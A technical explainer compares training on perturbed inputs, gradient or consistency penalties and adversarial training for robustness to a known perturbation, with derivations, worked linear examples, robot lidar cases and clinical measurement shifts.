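# Training on perturbed observations versus regularisation for robustness to a known type of perturbation

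## What are the two approaches, and what does it mean to know the perturbation?

Machine-learning models often have to work from imperfect inputs. A distance sensor may be off by a few centimetres, or a user may add an irrelevant opinion to a factual question. Such a change is a perturbation if it should not alter the correct answer or action. Engineers can prepare a model for perturbations in two broad ways. Augmentation means training on perturbed inputs while keeping the original labels or rewards. Regularisation here means adding to the training loss a penalty that grows with the model's sensitivity to its input. Which works better depends partly on how much the engineers know, before training, about the perturbation the model will encounter.

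Liu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *LiDAR Signals for Robot Locomotion*, used perturbed observations to train a four-legged robot to jump gaps, climb steps and clear hurdles with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. They trained it in simulation, where every distance is exact. Real lidars make errors, so the team shifted the simulated distances at random by up to 5 cm either way. They also added random errors of up to 4 degrees to the robot's estimate of its own tilt and moved the edges of the region it senses by up to 5 cm. The physical robot succeeded in 71.7% of trials after this training, compared with 56.7% for a version trained without the random errors, which had done slightly better in simulation. The difference on the physical robot is nine successes in 60 trials, and the team removed all the random errors together, so the result is suggestive and shows little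 about the effect of the distance noise alone.

If the team had used a penalty instead, the simulated distances would have stayed exact, and the loss would have included an extra term for how much the leg commands change when the distances change slightly. The team would not have needed a figure for the sensor's error, but it would have had to choose the weight of the extra term. Because the term applies equally to changes caused by noise and by terrain, it would have discouraged strong reactions to the real edge of a gap as well as to misreadings.

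### The perturbation kernel

The perturbation kernel, T(y|x), is the probability that the model receives y when the true input is x. It describes the perturbation completely, so we can use it to state what a designer knows. *Observational Robustness and Invariances in Reinforcement Learning via Lexicographic Objectives* (Jarne Ornia, Romao and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation for noisy measurements, but it also fits other cases. Compressing an image at a fixed quality setting gives a kernel with all its probability on a single y. For a language model, x may be a plain question and y the same question with a misleading hint attached.

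Robotics has a textbook kernel for distance sensors. As University of Chicago's *Class Meeting 05* sets it out, the probability of a reading is a weighted sum of four parts:

- a bell curve around the true distance, for ordinary measurement error;
- a curve that favours short readings, for unexpected objects such as a person crossing the beam;
- a spike at the sensor's maximum range, for obstacles it misses, such as black surfaces that absorb the light;
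- a flat part, for readings with no explanation.

St. Francis Xavier University's *Sensor Models* works through an example with a true distance of 10 m, a maximum range of 13 m and a standard deviation of 0.5 m for the bell curve. The four parts of the kernel have weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. Ordinary error therefore accounts for four readings in five, and a designer who trains on Gaussian noise alone leaves out the rest. The kernel also changes with x. A person in front of a wall can only shorten the reading, so the second part runs only from zero to the true distance.

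The kernel must fit the definition of a perturbation, which means that it must not alter the label. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) make this assumption explicit in *Squared ℓ2 Norm as Consistency Loss for Leveraging Augmented Data*. For example, a 45 cm step is still recognisable as a step after a 5 cm error, but a 40 cm error can erase it from the data, and then no training method can recover the right action from that reading alone.

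### Observation, policy and reward

The robot is an agent, which means that it acts repeatedly and each action affects what it meets next. Its *observation* is the information it receives at each moment. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Mobile Robots with Reinforcement Learning* (Salimpour, Peña-Queralta and colleagues, 2025), a wheeled robot observes a set of lidar distances, the distance and angle to its goal, and its own last speeds. Its *policy* is the rule that turns this observation into an action, here a forward speed and a turning speed. The *reward* is a running score. The robot gains points for getting closer to the goal and loses points for coming too near an obstacle. It also gains 30 points on arrival and loses 30 for colliding or running out of time. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to raise the total. An observation is different from the true state of the world. In *Learning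 from World Feedback* (2026), the true state of the simulated robot is six numbers for position, heading and motion, which the agent never sees. It receives 37 other numbers, including 32 lidar distances with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 2 cm. This kind of noise changes what the agent observes but not the world itself, so the robot still loses points for a collision even if the lidar showed a clear path.

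### Three training objectives

Here f is the model, x the true input, c the correct answer, ℓ the loss on one example and E an average. Ordinary training minimises the clean loss, E[ℓ(f(x), c)]. Each robust method changes this expression differently.

**Augmentation:** minimise E[ ℓ(f(y), c) ], with y drawn from T(y|x).

This is the average loss on inputs as the sensor would deliver them, scored against the answers for the true inputs. Training approximates the average over y by drawing a fresh y each time an example comes up. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the same objective with additive noise from what they call a known distribution, and trace the technique back to 1992. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) derives it from an objective that also optimises the distribution of perturbations, and notes that fixing this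 distribution turns the method into random data augmentation.

**Penalty:** minimise E[ ℓ(f(x), c) ] + λ · E[ S(f, x) ].

This is the clean loss plus λ times a measure S of how sensitive the model is around x. *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization* (Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida, 2019) sets S to the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian J(x), the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. To first order, f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + J(x)δ for a small change δ, so small derivatives mean a small change in output whichever direction δ takes. In the paper's test on handwritten digits, the penalty cut the size of the Jacobian from 32.9 to 1.1 while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 99%. Training took roughly 1.3 times as much computation. *DREG* (2026), which proposes a layer-by-layer version, traces the idea back through double backpropagation and contractive autoencoders.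 The approximation is reliable only for small changes. When a person steps into the beam and a 10 m reading drops to 2 m, the derivatives at 10 m are a poor guide to what the model will do.

**Adversarial training:** minimise E[ max ℓ(f(x + δ), c) ], with the maximum over all δ of size at most ε.

In adversarial training, the loss on each example is the highest that any perturbation within the budget ε can cause. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) gave this objective its standard form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They approximate the maximum by repeatedly taking small steps that raise the loss, returning to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it, and then train the model on the resulting input. Adversarial training is therefore also a kind of augmentation, with a kernel that puts all its weight on the most harmful input and shifts as the model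 learns. It is attractive because it offers a guarantee that if the true maximum is low for an example, no allowed perturbation does much damage there.

The average effect of a perturbation can be much smaller than the maximum. Suppose a model adds up 32 distance readings, each with an independent error of standard deviation 2 cm. The errors partly cancel, so the sum is typically off by about 11 cm (2 × √32). An attacker who can shift each reading by 2 cm can push them all in the same direction and move the sum by 64 cm. Training against the attacker is excessive if only independent errors occur, and Robey and colleagues point out that adversarial training tends to lower performance on clean data. They propose an intermediate method that ignores the worst small fraction of perturbations and guards against the rest, but measuring that fraction again requires a probability distribution.

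### How much the designer knows

"Known perturbation" can mean several things, and the three objectives do not all need the same one.

A designer knows the *exact kernel* mostly when someone specified it, as with the simulated robot's 2 cm Gaussian noise, or when the perturbation is itself software, such as an image compressor.

More often the designer knows the *family but not its parameters*. De Laet, De Schutter and Bruyninckx (2014), in *A Rigorously Bayesian Beam Model and an Adaptive Full Scan Model*, derive the form of a distance sensor's errors from assumptions about how objects block the beam, then estimate the remaining parameters from recorded readings. The walking robot is another example, since its designers chose kinds of error and gave each a plausible range. They also recovered the directions in which the lidar fires its beams from 1,500 real scans, and replayed those directions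 in simulation. Replacing them with a regular pattern cut success on the real robot from 71.7% to 26.7%, a far bigger loss than leaving out the random errors. Beam directions are not strictly a perturbation, but the comparison is a good reason to measure a sensor before choosing how to simulate its noise.

Sometimes we know *only a bound on the perturbation's size*. This is the usual assumption about attackers, who will choose whatever works within that bound. For example, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) allows an adversary to change each number in an agent's observation by at most ε at every step.

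Sometimes the designer knows nothing about T. Jarne Ornia and colleagues study this case, in which agents train on true states, have no way to estimate T, and encounter the noise only once they are in use.

| What the designer knows | Augmentation | Penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact kernel | Draws y straight from T | Can match the penalty to T, or ignore T | Uses only the size of the perturbations |
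| Family, not parameters | Needs estimates, or a range to draw the parameters from | Can use the same estimates or range | Takes ε from the top of the range |
| Bound on size | Needs an invented distribution within the bound | Can penalise the largest change in output within ε | Has all it needs |
| Nothing | Needs a stand-in kernel | A Jacobian penalty still works unchanged | Needs an invented ε |

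Augmentation thus requires the most knowledge of the perturbation, and the Jacobian penalty the least. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so even a designer who knows the exact kernel cannot get ε directly from it. With a budget of three standard deviations per beam and 32 independent beams, about one scan in twelve will contain a reading outside the budget. The penalty still needs a value for λ, and choosing one tends to involve some knowledge of the noise. Hoffman and colleagues set theirs to 0.01 after checking both clean performance and robustness to white noise, so their tuning used a noise distribution even though their formula contains none.

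### Training data or training loss

It is tempting to equate augmentation with knowing the perturbation and penalties with not knowing it. The consistency penalty breaks that equation. It compares the model's output on a clean input with its output on a perturbed copy:

minimise E[ ℓ(f(x), c) ] + λ · E[ D(f(x), f(y)) ], with y drawn from a chosen kernel and D a measure of distance.

Zheng, Song and colleagues used this form for image models in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (2016). The perturbed copies are not compared with the labels and appear only in the second term. They chose this because, when they used noisy images as ordinary training examples for an image-ranking task, the ranking score fell from 7,312 to 6,300 at a noise level of 0.1 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) and to 5,065 at 0.2. Their kernel, Gaussian noise, was a substitute for the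 compression, resizing and cropping that they wanted the models to cope with.

How to produce the perturbed samples and how to train on them are therefore separate decisions. Wang and colleagues also draw this distinction, and for training they recommend penalising the squared distance between the model's raw output scores for the two inputs. Consistency training in language models is an unusually clear example of the two approaches. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes it in general as teaching a language model to behave similarly across related inputs. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) do this in two ways. Both methods use the same knowledge of the perturbation, in the form of pairs of a clean prompt and a wrapped prompt, which adds irrelevant text that may sway the answer.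 The first method trains the model to answer the wrapped prompt with the response it gave to the clean one. This is augmentation, except that the model supplies the labels. The second method doesn't use responses and instead penalises the squared difference between the model's internal activations on the two prompts.

Knowledge of the perturbation can be built into the loss without generating any perturbed samples. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) assumes Gaussian noise of known variance and uses a formula to compute its effect on the network, which avoids the extra computation that augmentation requires. *Learning Robust State Observers using Neural ODEs* (2022) presents both approaches for programs that estimate a system's hidden state from noisy measurements. Designers can add noise to the training data or penalise the settings that make the estimator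 react too fast, which an earlier analysis had identified as the source of its sensitivity. The paper treats the two as playing equivalent roles, citing a 1995 result by Christopher Bishop that holds under particular conditions.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues use the reverse combination. They assume no knowledge of T but still compute their penalty from perturbed samples, which they draw from a substitute kernel. They suggest a uniform kernel when no information is available.

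If noise training outperforms a Jacobian penalty on the same noise used in training, the reason may be that it acts through the data, or only that it used the perturbation kernel and the penalty did not. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment also needs to test a consistency penalty computed on samples from the same kernel.

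## When are training on noise and adding a penalty the same thing?

When the noise is small and random and the loss is squared error, training on noisy inputs has nearly the same effect as training on clean inputs with a penalty on the model's gradient. Bishop (1995) gave the standard argument in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. A Tikhonov penalty grows with the size of a function's derivatives, so it favours smooth functions. A designer who knows the noise variance can use it as the penalty's weight, λ. The equivalence is exact for linear models and approximate for neural networks, and a designer can check most of the conditions for the approximation before training.

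### Bishop's derivation

Take a model f with one output, a true input x and a correct answer c. The model receives x + e, where e is noise with mean zero and variance σ² in every coordinate, independent across coordinates. For small e, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x + e) ≈ f(x) + e·∇f + ½ eᵀHe.

Here ∇f is the gradient, which is the Jacobian of a model with a single output, and H is the table of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Subtracting c, squaring, and keeping terms up to second order in e gives

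(f(x + e) − c)² ≈ (f(x) − c)² + 2(f(x) − c)(e·∇f) + (e·∇f)² + (f(x) − c) eᵀHe.

Now average over the noise. The term with a single e disappears because e has mean zero. In the remaining two, the product of two different coordinates of e averages to zero and the square of one coordinate averages to σ². This leaves

E[(f(x + e) − c)²] ≈ (f(x) − c)² + σ²‖∇f‖² + σ²(f(x) − c)∇²f,

where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives along each coordinate.

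The gradient term, σ²‖∇f‖², is a sensible penalty because it is never negative and grows with the model's sensitivity. The curvature term, σ²(f(x) − c)∇²f, is less suitable because it has no lower limit. A program that minimised the whole expression directly could keep reducing it by bending f sharply wherever the model makes an error. The curvature term also requires second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. A. R. Webb had already published the expansion with both terms, and Bishop added an argument for dropping the curvature term.

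The argument considers all the examples that share the same x, whose answers may differ. Averaged over them, the error in the curvature term becomes f(x) − E[c|x], the gap between the model's output and the average answer. Without noise, a flexible enough model minimises squared error by closing this gap completely. With noise, the best f moves away from the average answer by an amount of order σ². The curvature term is σ² times the gap, so at the minimum it is only of order σ⁴, and for small σ² it is negligible beside the gradient term. Individual answers can still scatter widely around f(x), since only the average gap has to be small. What remains is

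minimise E[(f(x) − c)²] + σ² E[‖∇f‖²],

which is the penalty objective with S = ‖∇f‖² and λ = σ².

Bishop's conclusion that the same function minimises both objectives is slightly too strong. The curvature term is tiny at the minimum, but the position of the minimum depends on how fast the term changes there, and that rate is of order σ², as it is for the gradient term. Suppose c = x² exactly and the values of x are spread evenly over a long range. The best model for noisy inputs is then f(y) = y² + σ², while the penalised loss gives f(x) = x² + 2σ². Both approach x² as the noise shrinks, but the penalty's correction is twice as large. An (1996), in *The Effects of Adding Noise During Backpropagation Training on a Generalization Performance*, likewise describes the penalties that input noise produces as "related to, but distinct from" the usual ones.

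The discrepancy disappears in one case that matters for large networks. Leen, in *From Data Distributions to Regularization in Invariant Learning*, considers a network flexible enough that many settings of its weights match the average answers exactly. For all of these settings, the gap between the network's output and the average answer is zero, and so is the curvature term. Very small noise and a very small penalty therefore both select the setting among these with the smallest gradients.

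### Linear models and ridge regression

A linear model, f(x) = w·x, has no curvature, and its Taylor expansion stops after the gradient. The result is then exact for noise of any size:

E[(w·(x + e) − c)²] = (w·x − c)² + σ²‖w‖².

This is ridge regression, the standard method of penalising the sum of the squared weights. Only the mean and variance of the noise enter the formula, so Gaussian noise has the same effect as a coin flip between +σ and −σ. A constant term in the model is not penalised, as Bishop notes in a technical report of the same year, *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*.

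For example, take two data points, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and fit a line through the origin, f(x) = wx. A slope of 2 fits both points perfectly. If each input carries noise of variance 0.5, the expected total squared error is

(w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + 2 × 0.5 × w² = 5(w − 2)² + w².

The derivative, 10(w − 2) + 2w, is zero at w = 10/6, or about 1.67.

| Slope | Total squared error on clean inputs | Expected total on noisy inputs |
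|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 4.00 |
| 10/6 | 0.56 | 3.33 |

The flatter line predicts better if the noise is present in use, because a steep line magnifies errors in its input, but it predicts worse if the inputs are clean. Training on endless noisy copies of the two points and running ridge regression with λ = σ² for each point both give 10/6. For a linear model with zero-mean noise of known variance, there is therefore no reason to generate noisy data, since the formula gives the exact average with almost no computation.

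### The worst case for a linear model

Adversarial training has a similar counterpart. Let an attacker add δ to the input, with each coordinate of δ at most ε in size, and write r = w·x − c for the clean error. The attack changes the error to r + w·δ. To make this as large as possible, the attacker shifts every coordinate by the full ε, choosing each sign so that the contribution w_jδ_j has the same sign as r. The contributions then add up to ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Therefore

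max (w·(x + δ) − c)² = (|w·x − c| + ε‖w‖₁)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves this for any norm and extends it to other convex losses, including those for classification. If the attacker's budget limits the Euclidean length of δ instead, the Euclidean length of w replaces ‖w‖₁.

Multiplying out the square gives r² + 2ε|r|‖w‖₁ + ε²‖w‖₁². The middle term contains both the error and the weights, so adversarial training is not the clean loss plus a fixed penalty, and it can behave quite differently from ridge regression. In the two-point example, the best slope stays at 2 when ε = 0.5, and the worst-case total is 2.0. Any slope that misses the points leaves an error that the attacker can enlarge. The best slope remains at 2 until ε reaches 1.5, then falls steeply, and is zero from ε = 5/3. Ridge regression shrinks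 the slope gradually as soon as there is any noise. Ribeiro and colleagues prove more generally that, for models with more parameters than data points, adversarial training returns the exact fit with the smallest weights for every budget below a threshold, whereas ridge regression reaches its smallest-weight fit only in the limit as λ goes to zero.

For other data, this kind of adversarial training closely resembles an ordinary penalty. On records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that its weights were almost indistinguishable from those of lasso, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the squared error. One practical difference is that the usual guarantee for lasso requires a λ that grows with the noise in the answers c, while a suitable ε does not depend on that noise.

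This line of work goes back to Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*. Their attacker has a budget b_j for each feature, to spend across the whole training set. If X holds all the inputs, one per row, and c all the answers, the largest possible error is

‖Xw − c‖₂ + Σ b_j|w_j|.

The proof resembles the one above. The attacker aligns the disturbance of every feature with the current errors, and the effects add up. Here the error is not squared, and each feature has one budget across all examples, whereas adversarial training has a separate budget for each example. Xu and colleagues saw the result as a way to choose a penalty on physical grounds, since a designer who knows how noisy each feature is can set the b_j to match. If only the mean and variance of the noise are known, they compute a bound that the noise exceeds with at most a chosen probability. Earlier work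 had set a single limit on the disturbance to all features together, which leads to a penalty on ‖w‖₂. *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010), a survey, describes similar results for support vector machines, a family of classifiers.

### Large noise and curved models

Outside linear models, the equivalence depends on the Taylor expansion, which describes f only near x. For example, a robot's model might have an output that jumps from 0 to 1 when an obstacle comes within 1 m. At 1.10 m the output is flat, so the gradient penalty is practically zero. Yet noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm carries the reading across the threshold about 2.3% of the time, and training on noisy readings would include those errors. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their curvature is zero within each piece, but the slope changes when noise moves the input into another piece.

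*Noise Injection*, a 1997 paper by Grandvalet, Canu and Boucheron, makes this point more generally. Averaging a function over Gaussian noise blurs it in the same way that heat spreads through a material, and the quality of the Taylor approximation depends on how smooth the network is overall, not just near the data.

An experiment on a diffusion model, a type of image generator, suggests that the small-noise account can soon stop being useful. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) tests adding noise to the input that steers the generator, where the task is to detect artefacts in tissue images. Over an eightfold range of noise amplitude, the penalty should have grown 64-fold, but the measured effect stayed flat. This does not prove the formula wrong, because the benefit of a growing penalty might also level off, but it does mean that the formula could not predict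 the best noise level for this task. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) considers noise inside the network as well, and derives a penalty for Gaussian noise in all layers that accounts for most of the effect but not all of it.

### Structured and one-sided perturbations

When the noise is correlated, with covariance matrix Σ, the gradient term in the penalty changes from ‖∇f‖² to ∇fᵀΣ∇f, which is large only when the model is sensitive in directions where the noise is strong. In *Physiological Noise Augmentation Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Speech*, Ballyk, Kwon and colleagues (2026) use this result to explain their training method. They separate eye-movement and heartbeat signals from magnetic brain recordings, rescale them and mix them back in. To a first approximation, this penalises sensitivity to those signals and leaves the model free to respond to everything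 else. A plain ‖∇f‖² penalty would also suppress the response to brain activity.

The covariance can also change from one input to the next. For example, blanking out random pixels changes a bright pixel more than a dark one. For linear models, *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) expresses augmentation as ridge regression with a covariance that depends on the data.

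For rotations, shifts and other structured changes, Leen gives a formula that is exact for squared error at any size of perturbation. With y as the perturbed input,

E[(f(y) − c)²] = E[(f(x) − c)²] + E[(f(y) − f(x))²] + 2E[(f(x) − c)(f(y) − f(x))].

The middle term on the right is a consistency penalty with a weight of 1, so augmentation already includes one. It also includes a term for the correlation between the model's error on the clean input and the change the perturbation causes. This correlation term vanishes if the model ignores the perturbation completely or if its clean output equals the average answer. Otherwise, augmentation and a consistency penalty affect the model somewhat differently, even with identical samples. For very small transformations, the consistency penalty reduces to tangent prop, which penalises the derivative of the output along the direction in which, say, a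 slight rotation moves the image.

A perturbation with a non-zero mean breaks the equivalence more seriously, because the term with a single e no longer averages out to zero. Suppose the line in the two-point example has a constant term and the sensor always reads 0.5 too low. Training on the shifted inputs, 0.5 and 1.5, gives f(y) = 2y + 1, which fits both points exactly. Training on clean inputs with a penalty on the slope can only tilt the line around the midpoint of the two points, and for every value of λ the total squared error on the shifted inputs is at least 1. A designer who knew about a constant shift would correct the readings, but a shift that varies with the input, as when a person crosses a distance sensor's beam, is harder to remove by hand. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) finds a leftover first-order term of this kind for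 impulse noise, which corrupts individual pixels at random.

### A limited number of noisy copies

The penalty corresponds to the average over all possible noise, but training uses only a sample. In the two-point example, let the noise be a coin flip between +0.71 and −0.71, which has variance 0.5. There are four possible noisy copies of the data, and training on just one of them gives a slope of 1.39, 1.54, 1.87 or 3.28. The last is steeper than the slope without noise. Training on all four copies together gives exactly 10/6.

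Drawing fresh noise throughout training largely solves this problem. Hagiwara (2022), in *On gradient descent training under data augmentation with on-line noisy copies*, analysed linear regression on the original data plus K noisy copies. With new noise on every pass, training follows ridge regression on average, with the penalty multiplied by K/(K + 1) because one of the K + 1 data sets is clean. One copy gives half the full penalty and four copies give 80%. Fixed copies had a fairly similar effect when the model had fewer parameters than examples, but not with 100 input variables and 20 examples, because the model fitted the particular noise in the copies.

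Hagiwara also found that, when training in small batches, adding K extra copies of each example means K + 1 times as many updates per pass through the data, which works like a higher learning rate. Researchers who compare models after the same number of passes can therefore mistake the effect of the extra updates for an effect of the noise.

*On the Inherent Regularization Effects of Noise Injection During Training* (Dhifallah and Lu, 2021) studies training on fixed noisy copies of each example in a two-layer network whose first layer is random and untrained. In their analysis, this is equivalent to adding a ridge-type penalty only as the number of copies grows without limit, although in one simulation 180 copies came close. With fewer copies, the error on new data peaks when the network has just enough features to fit every noisy copy exactly. This peak occurs at one feature per example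 without copies, and at ten features per example with ten copies of each. The analysis relies on a mathematical conjecture, which they support with simulations.

Images need many more random draws. *A Data-Augmentation Is Worth A Thousand Samples* (Balestriero, Misra and LeCun, 2022) calculates the exact average effect of transformations such as shifts and rotations, and compares it with estimates from random draws. For a single image, about 10,000 draws were needed to estimate the effect well. Images in a training set can partly substitute for one another, but at least 50 augmented versions of each were still needed. Training with a fresh draw for each image on every pass would take at least 50 passes to provide them.

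### Classification losses

Most classifiers train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Bishop carried out the same expansion for this loss and obtained a gradient penalty with an additional weight. For a two-class model with predicted probability p and raw score z, the gradient term is

½σ² p(1 − p)‖∇z‖².

The weight p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the predicted probability is 50% and about 0.01 when it is 99%. For the same gradient, noise training therefore penalises the confident prediction about 25 times less. A plain Jacobian penalty has no such weight, so it is not equivalent to noise training for a classifier, even when the noise is tiny.

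Ballyk and colleagues derive the multi-class version and say the curvature term can be dropped if the model is nearly linear in the directions of the noise or if its predictions are already nearly correct. They infer that the approximation improves as training proceeds. It does in absolute terms, but as a prediction approaches the correct answer, the penalty's weight p(1 − p) shrinks at the same rate as the error that multiplies the curvature. The curvature term therefore remains just as important relative to the penalty, and for ordinary labels only near-linearity makes it safe to ignore.

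### Bishop's case for the penalty

If the two methods are nearly equivalent, the choice between them can depend on computation and convenience. In a technical report, Bishop compares four ways to limit the complexity of a network: regularisation (adding a penalty), training with noise, adjusting the size of the network, and stopping training early. He concludes that regularisation should be the method of choice for most applications. Two of his five reasons are objections to adjusting the network's size and to stopping early. The other three concern noise, and some of them have held up better than others.

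Bishop's argument about computation applied to batch optimisers, which process the entire data set before each update. They need many copies of the data to average out the noise, and Bishop used ten copies of each point in his own comparison. Minimising the penalised loss directly added relatively little computation. Neural networks now mostly train on small random batches, and adding fresh noise to a batch takes almost no computation. The penalty requires derivatives of derivatives, which *DREG* describes as a significant computational burden for a full network, although the approximation that Hoffman and colleagues use keeps this burden modest. Noise therefore now tends to require less computation than the penalty for neural networks, but the penalty still requires less for linear models.

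Bishop also argued that a penalty can express prior knowledge. His example was the tangent prop penalty, which makes a character recogniser insensitive to shifts and rotations. By Leen's result, training on slightly shifted and rotated characters expresses the same knowledge. This training also works for large rotations, where the derivative is no longer a good approximation, and it requires only a program that can rotate an image, while tangent prop requires the derivative of the rotation.

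Bishop's last reason was that good regularisers often have several separate coefficients, which the alternatives cannot easily reproduce. Input noise can reproduce some of them. Ballyk and colleagues, for example, can scale eye and heart signals independently, which amounts to one coefficient for each. But Bishop also had in mind separate penalties on the weights of different layers, which input noise cannot directly control.

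## Why does a known perturbation favour augmentation?

A deployed model should have low average loss on perturbed inputs, E[ℓ(f(y), c)], where y comes from the deployed kernel. Augmentation minimises exactly this loss if the designer can sample from that kernel. The penalty objective equals it only in special cases, such as linear models with zero-mean noise. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, a penalty can therefore at best match augmentation on the deployed perturbation. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) treats known image corruptions as a trivial case because designers can add them to the training data.

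Augmentation also works for large perturbations and for those with no useful derivative, such as image compression. Its biggest advantage is that the model can learn to undo the perturbation, whereas a general smoothness penalty can only make the model less sensitive. Under squared error, the best model for perturbed inputs outputs the average correct answer over all the true inputs that could have produced the one it received. For example, a distance sensor that fails to detect a black surface returns its maximum range. A robot trained on such readings can learn that one maximum reading among several short ones is probably an error, and rely on the neighbouring beams instead. A smoothness penalty would weaken the robot's response to every beam, including the correct ones.

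### A sensor that always reads 1 too high

The two-point example with a constant offset also shows what happens when the offset disappears. We again fit a line with a constant term to (1, 2) and (2, 4), but with a sensor that always adds 1, so the model receives 2 and 3 instead of the true inputs 1 and 2.

Training on clean inputs gives f(x) = 2x. This line outputs 4 and 6 on the shifted readings, but the correct answers are 2 and 4, so the total squared error is 2² + 2² = 8.

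Augmentation fits the line to (2, 2) and (3, 4), which gives f(y) = 2y − 2 = 2(y − 1). This line subtracts the offset and then applies the correct rule, so its error is 0.

As before, a slope penalty can only tilt the clean line around the midpoint, (1.5, 3), so f(x) = 3 + w(x − 1.5). Its errors on the shifted readings are 1 + 0.5w and 1.5w − 1, and the total is

(1 + 0.5w)² + (1.5w − 1)² = 2.5w² − 2w + 2.

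The smallest possible value is 1.6, at a slope of 0.4. To reach it, the designer has to choose λ = 1 by checking the error on shifted readings.

If the sensor's error were +1 or −1 with equal probability, its variance would be 1, and augmentation would be equivalent to a slope penalty with that same value, λ = 1. The penalty thus depends on the size of the offset but cannot use its sign. Knowing the sign reduces the error from 1.6 to 0.

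Now suppose someone repairs the sensor. The augmented line outputs 0 and 2 for the true inputs 1 and 2, so its error is 8. The penalised line outputs 2.8 and 3.2, for an error of 1.28.

| Training | Line | Error when the sensor reads 1 too high | Error when the sensor is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 2x | 8 | 0 |
| Shifted inputs | 2x − 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Clean inputs, slope penalty | 0.4x + 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.28 |
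| Equal mix of clean and shifted inputs | x + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The augmented line subtracts 1 from every input, so it is right on shifted readings and wrong on accurate ones. The penalty does not depend on the direction of the offset, so it improves predictions on shifted readings less than augmentation does, but it also does less harm when the offset disappears.

For linear models, *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* gives a formula that separates correction from smoothing. Let m(x) be the average reading for a true input x, and C the covariance of the readings around that average. Then

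E[(w·y − c)²] = (w·m(x) − c)² + wᵀCw.

With the offset sensor, m(x) = x + 1 and C = 0, so augmentation does no smoothing and its entire benefit comes from correction. A penalty on clean inputs still uses x instead of m(x) and can change only the smoothing term.

### Penalties matched to the perturbation

A penalty can also target the directions in which the perturbation moves the input, as with the eye and heart signals in brain recordings. *The Matching Principle* (Rajput, 2026) describes these directions by the matrix Σ = E[ΔΔᵀ], where Δ = y − x is the change to the input. For a linear model, Rajput proves that a strong enough penalty stops the perturbation from changing the output, provided that the penalty covers every direction in which the input moves. If it misses a direction, the output can still change, however large λ is.

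Rajput recommends penalising all directions equally by default when the perturbation's directions are unknown, because this leaves none out. However, the theorem concerns how far the output moves, and a model's output can stay still because it doesn't depend on the input. In Rajput's linear analysis, an equal penalty shrinks the response to useful and useless directions by the same factor, whereas a penalty matched to the perturbation can avoid shrinking the response to useful ones.

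Matching doesn't correct the offset, since Σ equals 1 whether the sensor reads 1 too high or 1 too low. A consistency penalty doesn't either, even though it uses samples from the exact kernel. For a line, f(x + 1) − f(x) = w, so penalising the squared difference between the outputs just penalises the slope, and the best achievable error is still 1.6. Augmentation succeeds here because it doesn't use the shifted readings alone but pairs them with their correct answers.

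### Conditions for the argument

The designer must be able to sample the kernel without much work or computation, which can be difficult even when the perturbation is easy to describe. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, simulated the motion blur of a flying bird by cutting the bird out of the photograph, blurring it and pasting it back onto a sharp background. A designer whose photographs come without object outlines would first have to produce those outlines.

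Each label must also still be correct after the perturbation. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how rotation can discard information that a classifier needs. Errors in the original labels are a related problem, because each perturbed copy repeats them. *Understanding Data Augmentation under Label Noise* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) concludes that augmentation can then amplify uncertainty and make a model generalise worse.

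The model needs enough capacity to undo the perturbation. If the line in the sensor example had no constant term, it could not subtract 1. Training on the shifted readings would then give a slope of 16/13, or about 1.23, and an error of 0.31. A slope penalty on clean inputs can produce the same line with a suitable λ, so augmentation's only remaining advantage would be finding this slope without tuning.

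The kernel must stay the same after training. If the offset changes from 1 to s, the augmented line's error is 8(s − 1)² and the penalised line's is 1.28 + 0.32s², so augmentation is better only when s is between about 0.58 and 1.5. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that noise that changes over time may also make the kernel infeasible to estimate.

Clinical prediction models estimate a patient's risk from measurements, but hospitals may use tests from different manufacturers or apply different cut-off points, as Luijken, Groenwold and van Smeden (2018) note in *Impact of non-transportable diverse measurement of predictors on performance of prediction models*. According to *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, a model performs worse when measurements are less precise in use than during development, and its predicted risks are too extreme. When measurements are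 more precise in use, the model tends to separate high-risk from low-risk patients better, but its predicted risks are too close to the average. For ranking patients, training on noisier data than the model will encounter is thus a milder mistake than training on cleaner data, though it still distorts the probabilities. A designer who expects such a change can estimate its effect by simulation, as *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* illustrates.

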